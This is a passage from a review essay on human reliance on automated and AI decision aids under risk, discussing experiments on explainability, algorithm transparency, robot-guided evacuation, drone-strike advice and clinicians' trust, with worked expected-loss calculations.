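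Citizens' juries have reached a similar view. Their members favoured accuracy over explainability in healthcare, but in other areas they considered explainability at least as important. They thought explanations could help people improve their prospects and help expose bias. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation in ways that a patient with a diseased retina perhaps cannot. People's preferences may therefore differ between medicine and hiring because of what they could do with an explanation, as well as how bad a mistake would be.

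People's personalities also affected their choices. Those who generally trusted AI systems tended to choose accuracy, and those who enjoyed exploring technical systems tended to choose transparency. All the experimental conditions together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in choices, so the field only weakly predicted what any one person wanted.

### When it is worth giving up accuracy

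Choosing a less accurate system can make sense if understanding it helps people to catch its errors. System A made errors in 25 per cent of cases, System B in 15 per cent and System C in 5 per cent. If users of C caught none of its errors, users of A would have to catch and correct 80 per cent of A's errors to do equally well, which would be difficult. Users of B would have to catch and correct two-thirds of B's errors.

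Giving up some accuracy for a rule that doctors can check is easier to justify when the difference in accuracy is smaller. Suppose that a dosing rule on an index card is wrong for 3 per cent of patients and a neural network for 2 per cent. A one-minute check catches 90 per cent of the rule's errors, because the doctor can see which facts about the patient it ignores, but the doctor has no useful way to check the network. Let *L* be the average loss from acting on wrong advice, in minutes of the doctor's time. The expected loss per patient is 0.02*L* with the network and 1 + 0.003*L* with the rule and a check, so the rule is better once *L* exceeds about 59 minutes.

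A doctor could therefore have good reason to use the network for vitamin C and the index card for heparin, even though the network is more accurate for both. The simpler aid is justified for heparin because a wrong dose is dangerous enough to make a good check worth the time. If the check caught only 30 per cent of the rule's errors, 2.1 per cent of doses would still be wrong, and the network would be better however high the stakes.

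This reasoning assumes that people understand simple models better and can use that understanding to find errors. One comparison of machine-learning models found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and models designed to be interpretable were no easier to explain than the others. The doctor may not face this choice if the network is as easy to explain as the rule, or if an equally accurate simple rule exists. Even a rule that fits on a card may not help a doctor who has never learned why kidney disease changes the dose.

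### When a method looks too simple

Experiments on how people use advice suggest that they may lose respect for an algorithm once they see how simple it is, which is another obstacle to a preference for simple automation. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, first noticed this in a class of business students. About 95 per cent of the students said they wanted to know how an algorithm worked before using its advice on a managerial task. But in an exercise on choosing which spare parts to stock, students who were told how a fairly simple algorithm worked followed its advice less often than those who received the same advice with no explanation.

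Haubitz and colleagues then ran a larger online experiment with 509 people. Participants saw a chart of demand for a product over ten periods and forecast the next one. After doing this for ten products, they saw an algorithm's forecasts and could change their own. The researchers measured the weight each person put on the advice, meaning how far they moved towards it. Someone who first forecast 900 units, saw advice of 1,000 and settled on 950 gave the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

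Everyone saw the same advice. One group learned nothing about where it came from. Another learned that the algorithm took the average of the last ten periods. The third group received an explanation of a neural network, including the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. Both explanations were true, because the researchers had built a simple and a complex algorithm that gave the same answers for these products.

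| What participants learned about the algorithm | Weight on advice | Reported understanding (1 to 7) | Average error of final forecasts (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 3.65 | 111 |
| It calculates an average | 36.5% | 6.36 | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 4.64 | 107 |

When two algorithms were equally accurate, participants relied more on the complex one. They followed the average least, even though they understood it best. This made their forecasts worse, because the advice alone had an average error of only 66 units, and every group would have done better by adopting it completely.

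People also differed in how simple they thought an algorithm was. Among those who had received an explanation, people who thought the method too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, while those who thought it too complex gave it about as much weight as those who thought it appropriate. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) call this pattern a plateau curve in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, the published version of this research. Use of the advice rises with perceived complexity until the method seems complex enough for the task, then levels off.

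In the 2021 experiment, participants rated the method after making their final forecasts. Some who had ignored the average may therefore have justified that choice by calling it too simple. That wouldn't explain why the groups differed, though, because the researchers had assigned the explanations at random.

Distrusting averages can be reasonable, since an average of past sales will forecast too little when sales are growing. In this experiment, however, demand varied around a fixed level, so the average was the best available forecast. People who knew the two algorithms were equally accurate might have treated them alike, but participants saw the actual demand only after finishing, so they had to judge the advice partly by whether the method sounded good enough.

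The stakes were also tiny, since each forecast could earn at most ten cents. Higher stakes could strengthen either reaction. A doctor might feel that an average is too crude for a decision that could kill somebody, or might be glad to have a method that anyone can check. Haubitz and colleagues varied complexity and transparency but not the consequences of a mistake, so we can't tell from their results which reaction would be stronger.

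A similar problem may occur in ordinary work. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied a large multinational fashion business and argue that people given an interpretable algorithm may perform worse (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*). Seeing how an algorithm works can give a person reasons to overrule it, but doing so improves performance only if those reasons are good.

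The findings on understandable automation therefore conflict less than they seem to. People say they want to understand AI, and say so more strongly when the stakes are high, but they may not be picturing a system that only takes an average. A doctor who asks for transparent software may want a sophisticated system that comes with explanations rather than a simple one.

### Automation with fewer functions

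People could prefer automation with fewer functions in dangerous situations because they learn about it faster. Suppose that one program doses only heparin, another doses ten drugs including heparin, and a doctor has seen each program get fifty doses right. Calculated as in the earlier example, the chance that the heparin program gets its next dose wrong is 1 in 52. The other program has been right five times for each drug, so if the doctor judges each function separately, the chance that it gets its next heparin dose wrong is 1 in 7.

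The two programs may be equally accurate, but the doctor has less evidence about the broader one. The doctor might use either if an error would be harmless, but has a good reason to choose the one with the longer record in the task at hand if an error could kill. However, a doctor who judged the broader program as a whole would see fifty successes for each program and have no reason to prefer the narrow one.

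In Yagoda's experiment on bomb disposal robots, participants became less willing to use the robots when they saw a higher level of risk, mainly for tasks that did not suit the robots. This suggests that people in danger pay more attention to whether a machine is right for the job. They would not necessarily choose a machine with fewer functions, since a robot that can do six jobs well suits more tasks than a robot that can do one.

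In a more recent study of manufacturing, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 134 industrial decision-makers completed three increasingly complex tasks using either a chatbot based on a large language model or a dashboard of charts and tables. The dashboard is simpler in its range of functions because it has a fixed set of displays, while a chatbot can respond to almost any question.

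The chatbot made the work feel less demanding and helped people finish the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Neither tool consistently led to more accurate decisions, and participants did not prefer to rely on the chatbot alone for later decisions. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two tools so that people can ask questions in ordinary language and still inspect the data.

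However, the tools differed in more than their range. A dashboard keeps its evidence on the screen, while a chatbot gives its answers one after another, and people may have valued seeing the data all at once. The study also varied how much information a decision required, not how much harm a mistake would do. A complicated decision about a production line can have little at stake, and a simple one, such as whether to stop a machine that has caught someone's arm, can have a lot.

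### How to test the preference

A better experiment would let people choose between a simple aid and a complex one, keep the aids equally accurate, and vary the danger. The virtual ramp would suit this experiment, because a virtual fall from 70 metres feels risky but cannot injure anyone. Participants would practise with both aids, then choose before each trial to use either aid or work by hand.

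Giving people the option of working by hand would help distinguish a preference for simple automation from a general move away from automation. Suppose that at half a metre, people choose the simple aid 40 per cent of the time, the complex one 40 per cent and manual work 20 per cent. If these shares become 30, 30 and 40 per cent at 70 metres, people are relying less on automation but still choosing the two aids equally often. If they become 50, 20 and 30 per cent, people are also moving towards the simple aid. Manual mistakes should also be able to break the ramp, so that working by hand isn't automatically safe.

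Researchers could make the aids equally accurate by using Haubitz and colleagues' method. Both aids would give the same advice, including the same mistakes, but one would use a rule that participants could understand and the other a neural network. Participants would learn through practice that both are wrong in, say, one trial in twenty. The researchers should also ask participants to estimate each aid's error rate, since some might choose the neural network only because they assume it is more accurate.

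Equal accuracy is harder to arrange when the aids differ in how much of the task they do. In the Berlin experiment, both aids were always right, but people still made better diagnoses with the decision automation. A fair test would have to match the results people achieve with each aid, perhaps by making the diagnosis easier for users of the information automation. A test of range of functions could give both aids the same software for diagnosing the atmosphere, and have only one of them also monitor the capsule and the weather.

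The researchers should vary the severity of harm separately from its probability, while keeping the aids' error rate the same. The ramp could be low or high, and a wrong coating could break it every time or one time in ten. People would be responding to severity if they moved towards the simple aid only on the high ramp, and to probability if they did so only when a wrong coating always broke the ramp.

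The experiment would need more people than the one in Berlin. If each person makes a single choice at one level of danger, about 170 people would have to choose an aid at each level. That would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the simple aid's share of those choices from 50 per cent at the lower level to 65 per cent at the higher one. Fewer people would be enough if everyone experienced both levels, but participants might then guess the purpose of the study. The slider studies by Nussberger and colleagues found a larger effect of stakes when people saw both levels, so it would be worth trying both designs.

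An experiment should let only some participants check the advice before walking out. If people in danger choose the understandable aid only when they can check its advice, they probably value it as a way to catch mistakes. If they also choose it when they can't check the advice, they must value it for some other reason, such as feeling more in control.

Finally, the researchers could make the simple aid gradually less accurate and record when people abandon it. Suppose the complex aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time and participants cannot check it, but a one-minute check catches 90 per cent of the simple aid's errors. Someone who checks the simple aid and wants only to minimise the expected loss of time should accept an error rate of up to 10 per cent from it when an error wastes 100 minutes, and up to 19 per cent when an error wastes 1,000. Someone who cannot check the simple aid, but would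 give up at most one minute to use it because they like it, should accept only 3 per cent at the lower stakes and 2.1 per cent at the higher. As the stakes rise, people should therefore give up more accuracy for simplicity if it helps them catch errors, but less if they merely like it.

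## When do people rely on automation more in danger?

In most of the experiments described so far, people who did not rely on automation had to do the task themselves. But the alternative is often another person's advice, and danger might make people doubt that person more than the machine. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which following the person was fatal. In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were about to collide, and automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. Both descended, the second because an air traffic controller had told him to, and the planes hit each other.

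### A human adviser or a map

*Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, online 2011, print 2012) reports the military navigation experiment mentioned earlier, which studied a similar conflict. Forty people chose a route for a military convoy, using an automated map and explicit advice from a human. Lyons and Stokes set the risk at low, moderate or high by changing how exposed the routes were to attack.

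In Lyons and Stokes's experiment, participants followed the human's advice less often when the risk was high. Lyons and Stokes infer that they relied more on the automation, but participants reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on one or the other. Later papers cite the experiment both as evidence that people rely more under risk and as evidence that they rely less, perhaps because the drop was in reliance on the human.

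If people rely less on the human at high risk, they must rely more on the map only if those were the only two options. Pearson and colleagues, who borrowed the task, describe three routes, one of which neither source recommended. Suppose that at low risk 50 per cent of people follow the human, 40 per cent follow the map and 10 per cent take the third route. If those shares become 35, 40 and 25 per cent at high risk, reliance on the human has fallen but reliance on the map has not changed. People do sometimes take the third route. In *Leading the Convoy*, 29 members of special-operations forces did the same task and took that route more often than students did.

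The map may also have had an advantage unrelated to automation. It showed past locations of roadside bombs and enemy-held areas, so participants could see why one route looked safer. If the human named a route without giving reasons, participants had only his word for it. People at high risk may then have preferred evidence they could inspect, whether it came from a machine or a person. Reasons can make a machine more persuasive too. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained its directions. A fairer comparison would have the human and the machine give equally good reasons, or none.

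Pearson and colleagues also object that the human's advice may have been inconsistent from one trial to the next and that 40 people may have been too few. They gave a version of the task to 126 students, each of whom chose one route. An intelligence officer recommended a route in a 30-second video, and the map favoured a different one.

Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more, though the link was weak. Each extra point of perceived risk went with about one extra point of trust in the officer, and these trust scores averaged 67 with a standard deviation of 9. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) analysed the same students' answers, taking workload into account, and found a slightly stronger link. Trust in the map did not vary with perceived risk, and route choice did not vary significantly with it. Students who found the task more demanding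 trusted the map less, which could matter in emergencies that overload people.

This contradicts Lyons and Stokes less directly than Pearson and colleagues suggest. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and recorded what people chose. Pearson and colleagues kept the danger the same, compared students who judged it differently, and asked about trust and risk only after the choice. A student who found the officer convincing may have judged the situation riskier because of what he said. A student could also trust the officer more and still take the map's route.

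*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared a human adviser with a robot that gave the same advice. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with one or the other in command-and-control exercises. They then read about an imaginary war and chose how far to sacrifice soldiers to save civilians, or the reverse. Both advisers recommended the option with the fewest total deaths. After hearing this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with the human.

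These cadets showed no sign of preferring a human's advice on a question of life and death. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a real difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet also faced the same stakes, so the study could not test whether greater danger makes either adviser more persuasive.

### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged something closer to a real emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room, where they completed a survey with the door closed. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at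 the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly on the way to the conference room. Its detours included going into the wrong room and driving in a circle twice. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, including those in smaller follow-up trials, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. In one follow-up trial, the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture piled inside. According to Computerworld, two people went where it pointed and two stayed beside it.

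Following the robot in the main experiment may have been reasonable. The way people had come in was full of smoke, and a second exit might well have been safer. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room may still be able to lead people to a fire exit. The dark-room trial is better evidence of over-reliance because people could see that the robot's directions were bad, but only a handful of people took part.

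The researchers also had no group that met the same robot without smoke or an alarm, so they could not measure how much the emergency increased reliance. They instead pointed to simulations without a realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes one such experiment. Online participants went through two virtual mazes and decided before each whether to have a robot guide. Some robots went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, while others took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. When the robot guided people badly, the share who said they trusted it dropped by 53 per cent, and people's decisions to use a robot closely matched their reported trust.

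The researchers suggest that the robot in the smoke became an authority figure that people under time pressure were inclined to obey. That may be right, but the two situations differed in other ways. People in the maze could decide without hurry whether to have a guide, whereas people in the building opened a door and found the robot already pointing. The maze robot had also failed earlier at the same task it was about to repeat.

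The maze participants were also under time pressure. One experiment offered a cash bonus for a quick exit, and the other set an imaginary deadline for survival. Comparing the two could in principle separate the effect of danger from that of money, but the experiments used different robots. A better test would use the same robot, building and time limit, and vary only whether people believed there was a fire.

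### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants imagined controlling an armed drone. They saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. They answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after seeing pictures of children and of the devastation from a drone strike.

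| | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students followed a life-sized humanoid about as often as a projection of it. Online participants changed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements even when the robot was a plain machine that communicated through a text box.

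Participants lost accuracy by listening to the robot, but they did not know that its advice was random. It told them that it could process such images and that it could be wrong. On average, online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If someone is right 72 per cent of the time, and believes that the robot is right 90 per cent of the time and makes its errors independently of theirs, they should change their answer when the two disagree, because they should put the chance that the robot is right at 78 per cent, although the true chance was 28 per cent.

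So people may have been mistaken in what they believed about the robot, not in how they acted on that belief. They had little chance to correct it because nobody told them which answers were right. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with them in about 4 of 12 trials, and this one disagreed in 6.

High stakes gave participants no particular reason to prefer their own memory to the robot's advice, because Holbrook and colleagues told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so neither answer was safe. They also could not check the advice, because the marked photograph was gone. In the verification threshold, *d* was therefore zero, and no increase in the stakes could make a check worthwhile.

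Holbrook and colleagues had no low-stakes group either. People might have changed their answers just as often if less had been at stake, so the experiments are evidence that grave stakes do not prevent over-reliance, but not that they cause it. The stakes may have affected which advice people resisted. In both experiments, participants were less willing to change from "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse.

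### Warnings and all-clears

The effect of danger may therefore depend on what the automation tells people to do. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested this with imaginary situations in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. Students learned how reliable each source was and chose which to follow.

In the aeroplane scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students had to shut one down, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. They generally followed the more reliable source, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Under the reliance inequality, people should choose this way when both options are equally drastic.

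In the nuclear scenario, the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether a reactor was overheating. An emergency shutdown would leave thousands of people without electricity for hours. The computer raised the alarm for half of the 61 students, and the gauges did for the other half. Skitka's average scores imply that students followed the computer about 68 per cent of the time when it recommended a shutdown, but only about 31 per cent of the time when it reported no problem. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

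Greater danger made students rely more on a computer that gave a warning and less on one that gave an all-clear. Their reliance on the gauges changed in the same way, so the change had little to do with the computer being automated.

A third scenario varied how dangerous it was to act on a warning. In it, 69 students decided whether to stop a car when its computer or its gauges indicated that the engine was overheating. They tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood, whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges, but in an unsafe one they showed no clear preference between stopping and driving on.

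Skitka calls the general preference for stopping or shutting down an "action bias", and considers it less rational than following the more reliable source. But acting on the less reliable source can be sensible when ignoring a true warning would be much worse than obeying a false one. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the reactor is overheating before either source reports. A computer that is right 80 per cent of the time then gives a warning, while gauges that are right 90 per cent of the time read normal. If their errors are independent, the chance that the reactor is overheating is now 31 per cent. Shutting it down is better if leaving an overheating reactor running would do more than 3.25 times as much harm as a shutdown. If overheating were less likely to begin with, the harm would have to be greater to justify a shutdown, but a release of radioactivity could easily be that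 harmful.

### Four differences between the experiments

The experiments differ in whether people could check the automation, how much other information they had, whether they had a safe alternative, and whether the automation warned of a danger or could cause one.

| Experiment | Chance to check | Basis for own judgement | Safe alternative | Role of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
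| Delivery game (Liehner and colleagues) | Could see its record only | Manual delivery always worked | Yes | Could injure people | Less reliance when people were at risk |
| Convoy (Lyons and Stokes) | Could inspect the map | Could compare routes | No | Showed where the danger was | Less reliance on the human at high risk |
| Smoke-filled building (Georgia Tech) | Little time | Knew one way out | Doubtful | Pointed a way out | 37 of 42 followed |
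| Drone strikes (Holbrook and colleagues) | None | A brief glimpse | No | Identified targets | Most disagreements changed the answer |
| Reactor (Skitka) | Could compare two sources | Only the two sources | Shutdown, at a price | Gave a warning or an all-clear | More reliance on warnings, less on all-clears |

Higher stakes seem to make people check automated advice more when they can. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of an imperfect aid. They could check its advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. When more money depended on a decision, they checked more and were more likely to reject wrong advice. Participants with a more transparent aid checked less and were no more accurate, so people may sometimes read an aid's reasons instead of checking its advice.

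A lack of time could have the opposite effect. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation* reports that people took longer to reject an AI partner's advice than to follow it, and longest when they were motivated and under high stress. If rejecting advice takes more thought, people in a hurry may follow it. But drivers in Zhang and colleagues' simulator studies tended to avoid a collision when they had little time, whatever the car suggested. None of these experiments varied both the danger and the time available for checking, so the idea that people follow automation in emergencies because they are rushed remains untested.

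There is better evidence that confidence matters, but it is only a correlation. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, and people who were unsure of a photograph may also have thought more highly of the robot. An experiment could test whether danger increases reliance mainly among people who doubt themselves by showing the photographs for longer to some participants and presenting the task as a harmless game to others.

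People in the delivery game were probably cautious largely because manual delivery never hurt anyone. Skitka's car scenario comes closest to testing this. It varied how safe it was to stop, and students stopped more readily when stopping was safe. But stopping meant following the computer in one version and ignoring it in the other. None of these experiments had people choose between automation and manual work while varying whether the manual work was safe.

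Skitka tested whether it matters which source reports the danger. None of these experiments directly tested the other three contrasts. Skitka's participants were students reading about imaginary emergencies, and the computer could only advise them, so it could be wrong about the reactor but could not damage it.

To test the other half of that contrast, researchers could have the same software either drive a forklift past bystanders in a simulated warehouse or warn a human driver when somebody is in the way. The software would have the same error rate in both jobs, and the bystanders would risk either bruises or death. If the contrast depends on the automation's role, then when a collision could kill, participants should let the software drive less often but brake more often in response to its warnings.

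## Do the findings hold for trained operators in real work?

Few participants in these experiments did dangerous work for a living, and none risked death by relying on automation. How well the results apply to real danger depends partly on what the researchers substituted for it.

### Substitutes for danger

Researchers can use a cover story to describe any harm, including death, and can change its probability and severity separately at almost no expense. The delivery game and the convoy task both worked this way. But participants lose nothing if they ignore the bystanders in the picture, and those who take the bystanders seriously may only be showing what they think a responsible person would do. Cover stories can show which kinds of harm people consider important, but they are a poor way to study how fear affects them.

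Losing money is a real loss of known size, so researchers can calculate the best choice and compare it with what people do. In Satterfield's drone experiment, the scoring determined when it was worth stepping in for the autonomous teammate. However, the sums are tiny compared with the value of a life. If a participant would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then losing the $40 at stake in the high-risk group is about as bad as a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying.

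The threat of a longer session is also mild, although it did raise people's ratings of risk in the flight-simulator experiment. The penalty depended on overall performance, so it gave people a reason to try harder at everything, whereas a pilot who could die if one particular alarm fails has a reason to worry about that alarm.

A virtual height comes closest to making people afraid for their own safety, and in the Berlin experiment it changed only how bad a failure would be. But participants who fall off a virtual ramp can learn from the fall and go on to the next trial, while people who do dangerous work have to learn about fatal errors from training, near misses and other people's accidents. Fear of heights might also make people check more to put off stepping onto the ramp.

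All these methods tend to make danger common. Researchers have only an hour or two with each participant, so they often let automation fail in 10 to 40 per cent of trials, or make six out of seven atmospheric conditions harmful. At work, a fatal failure may happen once in a career or never. The experiments can show whether people respond to a danger they have just heard about or experienced, but they tell us much less about how a nurse or pilot would respond if the chance of death rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 during years in which nothing went wrong.

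### Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four computer tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and the computer prompted them to do so when their performance dropped too low. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

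Neither aviators' general trust in automation, measured beforehand, nor their trust in this automated system, measured after each trial, predicted how long they left it on. The system's reliability made no significant difference either.

The type of task and the workload were better predictors. Across the 68 trials, aviators switched on automation without a prompt 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking, but 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. Using automation for an extra 10 per cent of the time was associated with a score about one point higher, but not with a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation after switching it on.

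Ranes and colleagues conclude that trust questionnaires are not enough to predict what aviators will do. But with 17 people, a simple correlation between general trust and use would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

The result for reliability differs from that of the delivery game, where people used unreliable vehicles much less. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels of reliability good enough. That could be sensible, because automation that is right 70 per cent of the time may do better than a person busy with three other tasks. Five minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference.

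The researchers did not vary the danger, and nobody was harmed if an aviator did badly. They recorded heart activity and eye movements, partly to measure perceived risk, but have not yet analysed these data. The study therefore can't show whether trained aviators rely less on automation when they are in danger. It does suggest that this could be hard to see in a real cockpit, because an engine fire makes the flight more dangerous and the pilot busier at the same time. The pilot might be warier of the automation but still use it more because of the extra work.

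### Clinicians and sicker patients

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, 47 per cent for a patient who was getting worse, and 44 per cent for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Strong distrust rose from 2 per cent for the stable patient to 12 per cent for the critically ill patient.

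These answers fit the claim that danger lowers trust, but the clinicians were thinking about hypothetical patients and did not have to act on any advice. They may also have expected AI to make more mistakes with critically ill patients, which would be a good reason to trust it less. In interviews, some worried about data quality, and an emergency physician complained that many recorded vital signs were "garbage".

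Darla and colleagues also asked five clinicians about a man in septic shock, a life-threatening response to infection. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine steps such as giving the initial fluids, and more open to it for complicated decisions such as choosing a drug to raise his blood pressure. The patient was in grave danger throughout, so the difference seems to be that the clinicians wanted help where they were less sure of their own judgement. Five people are too few to establish this.

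Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, randomly assigned 420 US physicians to one of two hypothetical decisions made with an AI tool: whether to prescribe an antidepressant (higher risk) or whether to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment (lower risk). The type of decision had no significant effect on the main outcomes, the physicians' confidence and how much they thought the tool improved care. In exploratory analyses, physicians with the prescribing decision trusted the tool slightly less and reported relying more on their own examination. Each difference was about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

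The exploratory results agree with the survey, but they are weak evidence. Kim and colleagues reported correcting the main results for the number of tests, but did not report doing so for the exploratory ones. The two decisions also differed in the patient's condition as well as the risk, and an antidepressant is far less dangerous than a wrong dose of heparin.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured what doctors did in a more realistic experiment. Their study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug, then saw an AI's recommendation. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses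 or underdoses.

Physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones if the system were about to give the doses automatically. They asked for a second opinion in 57 per cent of cases after unsafe advice and 36 per cent after safe advice. But eye-tracking, which worked for half of them, showed that they did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. They may not have needed to, because they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, which they could compare with the AI's.

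Doctors who see the AI's dose before choosing their own might catch fewer errors. Needless stops also matter more when errors are rare. If 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Festor and colleagues found that doctors respond to bad advice, but they varied only the safety of the advice and not the severity of the illness, so they didn't test whether doctors check good advice more when a patient is sicker.

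Experienced clinicians can be more willing to overrule AI and still be wrong more often than right when they do. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. When the two disagreed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for senior residents and 80 per cent for junior residents. Clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right in only 32 per cent of cases, and professors who did so were right in 42 per cent.

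Results from laypeople may not carry over to experts. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that dermatologists using AI advice got significantly different results from participants in an earlier experiment who sorted pictures by art period. The dermatologists had more expertise and made more serious decisions, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

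### The effort of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what automation recommends and stop looking for other evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, such as missing a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, such as obeying a wrong alert. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviews research on this bias in health care and other fields. Human factors researchers had generally thought it occurred only when people were doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks too, typically when people were making a diagnosis and the automation's advice was hard to verify.

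Advice that is hard to verify takes longer to check, and the check may also miss more errors. A wrong dose does more harm to a critically ill patient, but checking the dose also takes more effort because the patient may take many drugs and have many abnormal test results. In the earlier heparin example, if a check takes five minutes instead of one, the loss needed to justify it rises from 111 to about 556 minutes of the doctor's time. A fatal error would still justify the check, but a doctor with several such patients may not have five minutes for each.

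Lyell and Coiera attribute automation bias to cognitive load, the amount of mental effort a decision takes, but warn that few of the studies compared it statistically with a control condition. Not every experiment supports their explanation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants made both kinds of error, but more complex tasks and interruptions did not make these errors more likely. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so the researchers recommend helping clinicians to verify alerts rather than discouraging them from using the software, though they add that attempts to do this have had little success.

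### When nothing goes wrong

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly without consequences. A doctor who has used dosing software for a year without harming a patient may feel less afraid to follow it than on the first day, even if the software has not become any safer.

Some decline in checking is justified, because each correct dose is evidence that the software works, but the decline should be slow when an error could kill. Suppose that one wrong dose in ten is fatal, and that the doctor considers preventing a death worth 10,000 hours of work. *L* is then 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes. If a one-minute check catches 90 per cent of errors, it is worth doing if the chance of an error is above 1 in 54,000. A doctor who starts with no opinion of the software, and estimates its error rate as in the earlier Beta example, would need to see about 54,000 correct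 doses in a row before giving up the check, far more than a few hundred.

A lack of accidents is also weaker evidence than a run of correct doses. If the software gets 2 per cent of doses wrong, but only one wrong dose in ten does noticeable harm, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of 200 patients will be noticeably harmed. The doctor could easily take this for a perfect record, whereas someone who checked the doses would expect to find about four errors.

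According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable and they are handling several other tasks at the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case as normal. This combination is dangerous because a tired doctor has no particular reason to recheck a case labelled normal.

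Danger may slow the decline in checking, as it did over 32 trials on the virtual ramp. It is unknown whether this effect would last through months of work, because people can get used to danger as well as to reliable automation.

Habituation can also lead to under-reliance, as when staff learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

### What override records show

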